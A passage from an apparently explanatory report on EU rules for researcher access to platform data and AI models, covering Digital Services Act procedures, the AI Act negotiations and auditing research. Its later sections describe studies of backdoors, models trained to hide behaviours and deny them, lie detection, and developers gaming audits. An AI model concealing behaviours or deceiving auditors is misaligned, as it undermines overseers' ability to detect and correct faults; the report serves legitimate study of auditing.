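Under Article 40, the platform cannot simply refuse a request, but it may ask the coordinator to amend the request within 15 days of receiving it. The platform may argue that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It must also propose another means of access, or other data that would be sufficient for the research.

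The coordinator has 15 days to decide. If the platform claims not to have the data, the coordinator considers whether the platform has substantiated this and whether the problem is permanent. Encryption might justify such a claim. If the platform claims that disclosure would be dangerous, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce it.

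The video platform might object that a competitor could use the ranking scores to copy its system, and it might offer weekly averages for all teenagers instead. Averages would not be sufficient for this study because they would hide what happened to the few teenagers who received hundreds of weight-loss videos. The coordinator could let the platform replace the exact scores with the order in which it ranked the videos, and require the team to analyze the data on a secure system.

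This treatment of trade secrets favours access but leaves some uncertainty. The Digital Services Act's recital against refusing necessary data on commercial grounds is firm. The delegated act has a softer recital, under which commercial considerations do not "automatically" justify refusal and should normally change how access is given. A coordinator might read "automatically" as permission to withhold an exceptionally sensitive item. Neither recital is binding, so a court may have to settle the point.

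A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision has five working days to ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline. If the coordinator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to appoint an impartial mediator and start the mediation, which can last up to 40 working days. The platform pays for it. The coordinator may invite the researchers to take part, though they have no right to attend.

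Mediation cannot force the coordinator to change its decision on the amendment, which stands if the talks fail. Either side can also go to court before, during or after the mediation. The delegated act does not offer mediation to researchers whose applications the coordinator has rejected.

### A timetable for the invented request

The table shows the latest dates if the Dutch team applied on 1 February 2027 and the platform used every opportunity to object. Working days here are Monday to Friday, including public holidays. Excluding the holidays would make the later dates somewhat later.

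| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The team applies | None |
| 24 May | The Irish coordinator issues a reasoned request | 80 working days from application |
| 8 June | The platform asks for an amendment | 15 days from receipt |
| 23 June | The coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| 30 June | The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| 28 July | Mediation begins | 20 working days from the platform's request |
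| 21 September | Mediation ends | 40 working days, including the first day |
| 19 October | The platform gives access | The coordinator sets the date; four weeks assumed here |
| 22 October | The platform confirms this to the coordinator | 3 working days |

In this case the team waits about 37 weeks. If the platform had accepted the original request and the coordinator had given the platform the same four weeks, access would have begun on 21 June, after 20 weeks.

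Seiling, Ohme and colleagues put the maximum at 175 working days, and van de Kerkhof puts it at 150. Both count the two 15-day periods as working days, although Article 40 uses only the word "days" and the delegated act uses "working days" where that is the intended unit. Van de Kerkhof also leaves out the 25 working days for requesting and arranging mediation. The correct total is 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks.

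The wait could be even longer, because the coordinator can extend its first deadline, the platform needs time to deliver the data, and a court case could add a much longer delay. Van de Kerkhof points out that researchers on fixed-term funding might receive their data after their money runs out. A doctoral student with three years of funding could probably absorb a 37-week wait, but someone on a one-year contract could not.

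### Working with the data

The coordinator decides how the team will access the data. The platform might send less sensitive material as files. For teenagers' viewing histories, the coordinator would more likely require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse data but not remove them. The system's operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project.

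Either the platform or a third party can operate the system. The choice could affect the team's independence, because a platform that ran the system and kept the access records might be able to follow the research as it progressed. Still, the team could analyse individual users' data itself, unlike the academics in Meta's 2020 election project. The platform may restrict standard analytical tools only if the reasoned request provides for it. It must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain what each variable means, and changelogs, which record changes to a system. A changelog might have alerted outside researchers to Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election.

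The delegated act confirms that Article 40(4) gives the platform a lawful reason under the GDPR to hand over personal data. The researchers need their own, normally a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. They must also show that they have considered the risks to users, for example through a data protection impact assessment, which is a structured study of what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

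The team may use the data only for the approved project. Coimisiún na Meán does not allow vetted researchers to share the data with researchers outside the application or with journal reviewers. Anyone who joins the team later must apply, and the whole team must apply again if it wants more time or has a new research question.

These limits protect the teenagers in the dataset, but they make mistakes harder to find. To reuse vetted data the way Bagchi and colleagues reused Facebook's links dataset, researchers would need a new application and perhaps another 37 weeks. The Act requires annual independent audits of each platform's compliance, including with Article 40. However, the delegated act does not require anyone to check that a particular dataset is complete before researchers start work, a step Social Science One had wanted.

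The coordinator can end access early if it finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, for instance after taking a job with a competitor. It may investigate on its own initiative or after a tip from a third party, possibly the platform. It must let the researcher respond before it decides. After the project, the researcher must publish the results free of charge, without exposing the users studied.

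### Researchers outside the EU

A university in Brazil or the United States can apply on the same conditions as one in the Netherlands, but the research must concern a risk in the EU. An American team could therefore use Article 40 to get data for a study of how a platform affected a German election, but not an American one. Since the United States has no coordinator, the team would apply directly to the coordinator in the platform's EU country.

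Personal data may leave the EU only with the safeguards that the GDPR requires for international transfers, and the reasoned request must address them. Van de Kerkhof doubts that this is enough. He fears that governments could pressure universities to hand over Europeans' data, and mentions Russia and Florida. The draft delegated act required coordinators to consult data protection authorities, but the final version makes consultation optional. It lets coordinators take longer over an application because of possible risks to EU security, but gives no guidance on how to weigh those risks.

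A coordinator could partly address this concern by refusing applicants who cannot show that they would keep the data secure, which is one of the seven conditions. That would also exclude some honest researchers because of where they work. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues expect that many researchers outside Europe will need a strong European partner to gain access.

### Fines

A coordinator can order a platform to share data, but it cannot fine a very large platform for ignoring the order. Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, and it has opened cases over access to public data against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 14 days to reply.

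If the Commission then finds an infringement, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that still does not comply with the decision risks further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission can impose these fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. If a platform supplied an incomplete dataset by accident, as Facebook did with Social Science One, the Commission would have to show that the company was at least negligent.

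## Why the AI Act was written without a researcher right, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, four months after proposing the Digital Services Act. Unlike the Digital Services Act proposal, the AI Act proposal gave researchers no right to demand anything from the companies it covered, and the EU did not add one before adopting the law in 2024.

Hartmann and colleagues compared the outside checks in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform chooses the firm that audits it each year but may not keep the same firm for more than ten years in a row. Article 40 lets researchers look for problems that the platform and its auditors have missed.

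The AI Act's oldest rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants and AI inside medical devices. The developer of recruitment software normally decides for itself whether it meets the Act's requirements. An outside certifier, called a notified body, assesses AI in products that already need an outside assessment. Developers may also use a notified body for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

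According to Hartmann and colleagues, a notified body can access the training and test data and, on request, the trained model and its parameters. So EU legislators were willing to give some outsiders white-box access, but they reserved it for certifiers, who must keep what they learn confidential. By contrast, a vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act must publish their results.

Hartmann and colleagues found it surprising that the AI Act omitted a researcher right, because the Act encourages access to datasets. That encouragement is weaker evidence than they suggest. It comes from a recital that is part of a plan for shared European "data spaces", which would supply good data to people who build and assess AI systems. A legislator could support that plan without wanting to let critics examine companies. The main finding of Hartmann and colleagues doesn't depend on the recital.

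### A law about products, 2021 and 2022

The Commission modelled the AI Act on the EU's product-safety laws, which cover goods such as machinery and toys. Under these laws, the manufacturer checks the product against legal requirements, usually using technical standards. Certifiers examine some of the riskier products, and national authorities can inspect goods on the market and order recalls.

Product-safety laws had little need for a researcher right, because a scientist who doubts the safety of a toy can buy one and take it apart. Researchers usually can't check recruitment software for fairness this way, because it runs on a company's computers and only employers use it. The Commission adopted the product-safety model for the AI Act without adding anything to make up for this difference.

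The explanatory memorandum that accompanied the proposal justified letting most developers assess their own high-risk systems on the grounds that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. It also said the transparency duties would not unduly harm intellectual property, because they would cover only the information that individuals needed to seek a legal remedy and that authorities needed to supervise compliance. The memorandum did not discuss a right of access for researchers, but its reasoning left no obvious room for one.

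The Commission's impact assessment compared a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk systems and binding rules for all AI. These options differed mainly in how many systems the law would cover and how strictly it would regulate them, and who outside the company could inspect a system was secondary.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It added an article on general-purpose AI systems, but the article was meant for businesses that built products on those systems. If a company built recruitment software on someone else's general-purpose system, the two companies needed to know which of them was responsible for what.

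The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a compromise text from October 2022, required authorities, certifiers and anyone else involved in applying the law to respect confidentiality and thereby protect intellectual property, among other things. The text combined amendments from several political groups, including conservatives, liberals and social democrats, so concern about business secrets was widespread in Parliament a year before the dispute over large AI models.

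### Parliament adds foundation models, 2023

On 11 May 2023 the parliamentary committees for the internal market and civil liberties agreed on duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The law blog Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the addition perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The full European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments on 14 June.

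Parliament's new Article 28b gave the involvement of independent experts as an example of a suitable method for identifying a model's risks and evaluating its performance. The developer would have chosen the experts and could have used another method, so the experts would have been external evaluators at most.

Members of Parliament proposed thousands of amendments to the Act, and the amendment numbers in the October 2022 compromise text go above 2,800. It is unclear whether any of these amendments would have given researchers a right of access, but the final law does not include one.

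Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. The first took place on the evening of Parliament's vote. Two more, in July and October, dealt mostly with less controversial matters and with the definition of high-risk systems. The negotiators planned to discuss foundation models in earnest at the fourth, on 24 October.

### The vetted red-testers of October 2023

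Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states. A week before the fourth trilogue, it sent their ambassadors a note with possible compromises on foundation models (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The note contained the most extensive plan for outside scrutiny in the drafts from 2023.

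Every developer of a foundation model would have had to document the model and test it against standard benchmarks. Developers of "very capable" models would also have had to arrange regular external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. A new AI Office would have vetted the testers, kept a register of them and received their results. Once the model was on the market, "independent auditors/researchers" would have carried out regular compliance checks organised by the Office.

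The external testing would also have applied to widely used systems built on these models. The presidency provisionally suggested a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. The 45 million figure matches the Digital Services Act's threshold for very large platforms, though that law counts monthly users rather than registered ones.

The presidency openly borrowed from the Digital Services Act, but not its provision for vetted researchers. It based the vetted red-testers on the Act's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must prioritise. It also suggested that the AI Office might resemble the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which supports enforcement of the Act.

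The difference would have mattered to someone studying delusions among chatbot users. A vetted red-tester could have tested a new model before its release and recorded how often it endorsed a delusion. The tester would have had no right to the conversation logs needed to count affected users, and the note included nothing about publishing the results. The compliance researchers would have worked for the AI Office, checking whether developers had met their transparency duties.

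So even this plan would not have created an equivalent of Article 40 for AI models. But it would have gone further than Parliament's Article 28b by requiring companies to give access to outsiders whom a public body had approved.

### How mandatory outside testing disappeared

After the trilogue of 24 October, an agreement on stricter duties for the most powerful models seemed close. Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The presidency then began drafting legal text for the stricter duties.

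Its proposal of 7 November already weakened outsiders' position. Red teams would still test "high-impact" models, but they could be internal or external, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission would be able to demand access to a model during an investigation.

The talks broke down on 10 November. Bareis (2023) recounts that Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. Developers would write the cards themselves and so decide what outsiders learned from them. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, called these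 requirements minimal.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the stricter tier for powerful models but weakened the rules overall, according to Tech Policy Press's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

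The next day the presidency sent the ambassadors a new text. This second note, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), described its duties for developers as "very limited" and dropped the vetted red-testers and their register. Developers of the most powerful models would assess and reduce systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them, and could show that they had done so by following a code of practice. The Commission could invite developers and national authorities to draw up the code, and civil society groups "may support the process".

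Scientists could now sit on a scientific panel that advised the AI Office and warned it about dangerous models, or evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf. The Commission would select the people for both roles. The table compares these experts with the red-testers in the October plan and with vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act.

| | Vetted researcher, Digital Services Act | Vetted red-tester, October draft | Appointed expert, November draft |
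|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves them | A national regulator | The AI Office | The Commission |
| What they look for | An answer to their own question about systemic risk | Weaknesses in a model before its release | Breaches of the law or systemic risks that the Commission is investigating |
| What they receive | Data about a service and its users | A model to test | Remote access to a model, for example through an API |
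| Who receives the findings | The public | The AI Office | The Commission |

The October note had suggested that the AI Office collect complaints from citizens, but the November text gave only "downstream providers" (companies that build products on someone else's model) a formal right to complain. A researcher who found a dangerous fault could still have written to the AI Office, but would have had no formal standing.

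On 1 December, the ambassadors were due to discuss models, access to source code, and fines, according to *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* (2023) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the deal included obligations for foundation models, so the three governments had not prevented binding rules.

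The final Act restored a duty to conduct adversarial testing of the most powerful models. A recital allows internal or independent external testing, much as the presidency had proposed on 7 November. The Act also kept the scientific panel and the Commission's power to evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints.

### What the negotiators put on record

The presidency negotiated for the Council, so its two notes are close to a participant's account of the talks. In them, the presidency gives reasons for several choices. For example, it wanted models supervised at EU level because the subject was so complex that expertise needed to be in one place. But it does not discuss a right of access for researchers or explain why they should have none. Hartmann and colleagues do not explain the omission either.

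The presidency came closest to explaining why mandatory external testing had disappeared when it wrote that the November text took account of "most recent feedback from the delegations", meaning the member states' representatives. It did not say which governments had commented on red-testers or what they had objected to.

Explanations of why the AI Act lacks a researcher right rest largely on inference. Dates help to test them, because an event in November 2023 cannot have shaped a draft from April 2021.

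### The product-safety explanation

The Act's origin in product-safety law best explains why the first draft had no researcher right. The influence of that law on the high-risk rules is well documented, and the memorandum named affected individuals and authorities among those who needed information. But it is an inference that the Commission left researchers out because it followed the product-safety model. It might have considered a researcher right and rejected it for another reason.

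Legal scholars call this kind of disclosure *qualified transparency*, an idea associated with the American law professor Frank Pasquale. It means that sensitive information goes only to selected bodies that can understand it and keep it safe. *High-risk AI transparency* (2025) examines the AI Act's duties towards oversight bodies in these terms. Qualified transparency can also include researchers, as it does under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, where a regulator selects the researchers and sets conditions for their access.

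The product-safety approach explains less about the rules for general-purpose models. By October 2023 the drafters had added systemic risks, a central supervisor and a plan for vetted testers, none of which comes from ordinary product approval. They took some of these ideas from the Digital Services Act and could also have taken Article 40, its provision on researcher access.

The lawmakers who wrote the AI Act are unlikely to have overlooked the idea of a researcher right. AlgorithmWatch's *DSA milestone* describes a letter that the organisation and the campaign group Global Witness sent to every member of the European Parliament's internal market committee in November 2021. The two groups asked for wider researcher access under the Digital Services Act and for the removal of the trade secrets exception. The same committee later shared responsibility for the AI Act. Its members had thus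 dealt with both the case for a researcher right and the main commercial objection to one.

### Lack of time

The negotiators were probably in a hurry. They first discussed the plan for foundation models at political level on 24 October 2023 and reached a deal 46 days later. Spain's Council presidency ended on 31 December, and Parliament faced elections in June 2024. Tech Policy Press warned that disagreement could considerably delay the law or even cause it to fail.

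A right to model access would have been hard to design in that time. Negotiators would have had to decide who qualified, what a developer had to provide, how to protect weights and users' conversations, and which authority would settle disputes. For the Digital Services Act, legislators had 16 months and a draft right to start from, and they still left much of the detail to a delegated act.

The EU could have used the same method in the AI Act, with a short article that established the right and empowered the Commission to write the rules later. The presidency's November text left other technical questions, such as how to update the threshold for powerful models, to later legislation. So lack of time made a detailed right unlikely, but it did not rule out a basic one.

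The negotiators' rush in late 2023 also does little to explain why researchers still cannot demand access to high-risk systems. The rules for these systems were in the Commission's first draft, and legislators had more than two and a half years to amend them. Hartmann and colleagues were particularly concerned about these systems, which can affect someone's job or welfare payments.

### Trade secrets, security and competitiveness

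Companies did ask for protection. The Polish Confederation Lewiatan, an employers' organisation, called for adequate protection of trade secrets and source code in *EU AI Act* (June 2023), its recommendations for the trilogues. According to Stanford CRFM, the French model developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the burden of compliance.

The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) responded to the presidency's October plan. The forum, which represents European AI businesses, issued it with three companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha. They complained that the plan would raise costs and slow companies' entry to the market, that it did not address business secrets and that the role of the vetted red-testers was unclear.

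But they proposed keeping the red-testers for closed models. A developer that kept its model closed would have had to admit external red-testers vetted by the AI Office before release, and independent auditors afterwards. A developer that published its model, documentation about its risks and a guide to responsible use would have had only the obligations that applied to all foundation models, including internal red-teaming and cooperation with the authorities.

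An industry group had proposed making outside testing compulsory for closed models, so it is hard to argue that the whole industry found such testing unacceptable. The proposal did suit companies that were willing to publish their models, and it put the extra costs on competitors that were not. It also let open developers withhold material to protect business secrets, an exception that could have become large.

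The three governments' opposition is a more convincing explanation for the retreat in November. The presidency had proposed mandatory external testing, made it optional on 7 November, and dropped it after the three governments blocked the talks three days later, saying that it had listened to member states. The public confrontation can't have been the only cause, because the testing became optional before it, but the governments may already have objected in private. France and Germany also had an economic reason to resist, since they had promising developers in Mistral and Aleph Alpha, though that does not prove what motivated them.

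Trade secrets are a less convincing explanation for the missing researcher right. The Digital Services Act already had an exception to protect them, and legislators could have put a similar one in the AI Act. The AI Act also lets certifiers see trained models under a duty of confidentiality, so legislators did not think commercial secrecy should prevent every outsider from examining one.

Security could have been a stronger objection, because someone might steal a powerful model's weights. The November text required developers to protect their most powerful models and the associated infrastructure against cyberattacks, but it did not connect this duty with research access. It also let the Commission's experts examine models remotely, and vetted researchers could have done the same. Legislators may have rejected researcher access for security reasons, but there is little evidence that they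 did.

*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) refers to work by Busuioc and colleagues on a "logic of secrecy" within the AI Act. Parliament's 2022 text on confidentiality fits that description. It required people who received information while applying the law to keep it confidential. That makes sense for an inspector, but access on those terms would be useless to a researcher whose purpose is to publish.

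### The AI Office and its scientists

Legislators may have believed that expert officials, helped by scientists, would make independent researchers unnecessary. The presidency's notes support part of this explanation. In its October note, the presidency called for a strong link with the scientific community "to support the enforcement" of the rules. In the November draft, this became a panel of experts who had to be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests.

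If the panel needed information for its tasks, it could send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission could then demand the information from the developer. The process looks a little like Article 40 in that scientists apply through a public authority. But only panel members could use it, only for the panel's official tasks, and they had to keep the information confidential.

These arrangements were adequate for helping officials enforce the law, but not for the other purposes of outside research. Researchers also look for harms that officials have not thought of, and sometimes examine whether officials are doing their job. A scientist who thought the AI Office was paying too little attention to delusions among chatbot users could have tried to persuade the panel, but could not have obtained the data to investigate independently.

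Neither note states that the panel was meant to replace a researcher right, so the idea that lawmakers considered it sufficient is an inference from what they created. That inference is reasonable for 2023, when the presidency twice had to decide what scientists should do and each time gave them tasks connected with testing or enforcement. It cannot explain the absence of a right from the 2021 draft, because the Commission had not yet proposed an AI Office or rules for general-purpose models.

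### Recital 118 and the Digital Services Act

The drafters might also have thought that the Digital Services Act already covered the AI models that mattered most. The evidence is a recital that first appeared in draft in the presidency's note of 28 November 2023 and became recital 118 of the final Act.

Under the recital, AI models and systems that a company has built into a very large platform or search engine are subject to the Digital Services Act's rules on assessing and reducing systemic risks. If the company follows those rules, authorities should presume that it has also met the corresponding duties under the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge in the model. An example might be the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

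A developer might supply the same model to a very large search engine and to a company that makes hospital software. The search engine must assess the risks of its AI-generated answers under the Digital Services Act, and a vetted researcher could use Article 40 to request data about those answers and how people used them. That law does not cover the hospital software, so the researcher would have no right to data about the model's mistakes there. The recital does not mention researchers or access to data, so it changes neither situation.

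The presidency described the recital as a clarification of how the two laws fit together on risk management and on "watermarking", the marking of AI-generated content. Its documented purpose was to coordinate companies' duties and avoid duplicate work. The inference that legislators relied on the Digital Services Act to give researchers access to AI is weak, because the recital appeared late and the drafts of 2021 and 2022 had no researcher right either.

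Relying on the Digital Services Act in 2023 would also have left out ChatGPT, the best-known AI product. Burnat and Davidson list 19 designated services, including Facebook, Google Search and Wikipedia, and none is a stand-alone chatbot. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT until August 2026.

The presidency seems to have known that the draft recital left questions open. Below it, the note contains a placeholder for further recitals on the relationship between the two laws.

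### Who was asking for access

Legislators often leave out what nobody strongly demands, and the demand for a researcher right was much more visible for the Digital Services Act than for the AI Act. Fifty civil society organisations and thousands of individuals supported AlgorithmWatch's two letters in 2021. They wanted a specific change to one article of the draft, which already contained a researcher right they could try to widen.

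During the AI Act negotiations, groups that wanted stricter rules for models often had priorities other than researcher access. RCG, a non-profit concerned with global catastrophic risks, asked negotiators to have independent auditors lead the testing of the most advanced models, examining both whether a model was capable of causing extreme harm and whether it had a tendency to do so. The Mozilla Foundation argued for binding duties on model developers, partly because small companies that build on a model may be unable to fix its faults. Both proposals would have increased scrutiny of models, but neither would have let researchers demand data.

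Hartmann and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch's concern that the lack of third-party access could make the AI Act less effective. A weaker campaign may therefore partly explain why the Act has no researcher right, but this too is an inference, and a full record of lobbying and amendments could change it.

After platforms closed their interfaces and Social Science One failed, social media researchers could tell legislators exactly what they needed and why they could not rely on voluntary schemes. But ChatGPT did not yet exist when the Commission drafted the AI Act, so few people outside the AI companies had tried to study a large language model in public use.

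## What outsiders learned about AI models on the companies' terms, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, outsiders could finally study a large language model in wide public use, but they had no right to anything beyond its replies. Since then they have worked with whatever OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and smaller developers chose to sell, lend or publish. They have learned a good deal this way, including how much some of the limits hindered their research.

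### How outsiders reach a closed model

Most researchers pay for access to models through developers' APIs. Anyone who can afford the queries can send thousands of test messages and record the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this level of access, because it produces evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice.

That is true of the version the researcher tests, but the public may be using a different one. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok whose standing instructions had changed. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A researcher who tested Grok only through an API could have missed all three.

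The API also limits which methods a researcher can use. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) examined whether AI agents base their actions on parts of their input they should disregard. Its full method requires the probability a model assigns to a word the researcher chooses. Some closed APIs report probabilities only for words the model produces, and others report none. The study therefore ran a weaker yes-or-no test on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and stated that this test was not equivalent to the main audit.

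Developers give some academics free API credits, and Moore and colleagues disclosed receiving them for their study of 19 chatbot users. These credits reduce the cost of queries but don't give researchers deeper access to the models. OpenAI has also run a "Red-Teaming Network" and a "Preparedness Challenge" for outsiders, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes both as support for the company's own evaluations.

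A few organisations test models before release, by invitation. They can still influence the product, and they may see more than customers do, such as the model's unedited reasoning. But they depend on the company for context. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

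Invited testers also have little time. Anthropic gave them about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, as it later did with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if evaluators have longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one they tested.

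Researchers can look inside a model without asking permission by downloading one with open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters when testing whether a method of detecting lies works on language models in general. But studying an open model cannot show how often ChatGPT endorses a delusion.

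Open-weight releases also leave out much about how a model was made. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher who finds strange behaviour in such a model may be unable to trace it to the data that caused it.

### What deeper access changes

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had by then received only black-box access and limited documentation, such as model cards.

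They mainly argue that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the messages a chatbot might receive. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Auditors who see only outputs also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

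White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the computations behind an answer, and fine-tune the model to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it normally doesn't show. Documentation and training data help them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because "no problem found" means little to a reader who doesn't know that.

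Google had taken a different view in 2021, when it lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is also only partly relevant to language models, whose behaviour depends largely on their weights.

The paper, however, reviews earlier research and does not measure how much an auditor gains from each level of access. Several of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from more access. Later experiments have tested the claim more directly, mostly on open or specially built models, because outsiders can't vary the depth of their access to a closed model.

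In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a neural network the auditor could train to analyse the results. They did this for three tasks.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. When the auditor's network was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. One would expect this, because a fairness gap is calculated from outputs. Consistent with this, Gender Shades successfully audited face-analysis software without seeing inside it.

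Another task was to catch a cheating developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's genuine response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from dishonest cases. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries they made. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, access to the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Even full access brought the average only to about 0.69.

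In the third task, detectors had to recognise lies told by four open language models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives approximate average scores.

| What the detector could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The replies, with or without word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a single internal layer was worth slightly more than thirty times as many transcripts. Further layers added almost nothing, except on Mistral's model. An auditor might therefore need to see only a small part of a model, which is fairly good news for companies worried about their secrets.

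The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and deeper access lowered the score on some kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned peculiarities of the training examples, in which the models lied because they were told to. An auditor looking for spontaneous deception in a commercial chatbot should therefore expect less from white-box access than the table suggests.

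*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the result least favourable to Casper's side. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to users, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

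With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read or altered the target's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but made almost no difference on several others. One of these tools lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

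Access to a model's internals doesn't help much if the auditor can't use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent sometimes neglected its tools or failed to separate useful evidence from noise. Better tools or a more capable agent could change the ranking. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. The training data may have mattered as much as the weights.

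The result also doesn't show that an ordinary customer account is enough, because the best tools in *AuditBench* controlled the form of the conversation in ways that a chat window does not allow. They count as black-box tools, but a developer would have to permit them. Some of the paper's authors work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and might prefer outsiders to manage without the weights. The team has released its models and code, so sceptics can repeat the experiment.

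*Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports an even clearer case in which the weights were unnecessary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited small networks of the kind that make clinical predictions, looking for a relationship that the researchers had planted in some of them. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs that contained one and raised no false alarms in the 21 that did not. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions.

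The largest of those networks had 38,401 weights, while Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion. An auditor can test a small clinical network on a good share of the cases that matter, but a chatbot accepts any text. Casper and colleagues originally doubted black-box audits for this reason, and the clinical study doesn't refute it.

The title of Casper and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong if it means every audit. Outsiders can measure many biases from outputs if they can make enough queries. They need more access when a developer might cheat, or when they want to catch a model lying and have few examples. None of these experiments gave auditors records of real use, so they don't show what a researcher could learn from a company's conversation logs.

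### Models that change during a study

Researchers who use an API usually assume that a named version of a model stays the same, and they have had few ways to check.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheap way to check whether a model had changed. Every hour they sent the model the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word, along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed. They therefore compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24, and recorded a suspected change only if the difference was far outside the model's usual variation. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this costs about 14 cents a year per model.

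Researchers monitored 189 API endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, for more than four months. They detected 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance that an endpoint would change during a six-month study.

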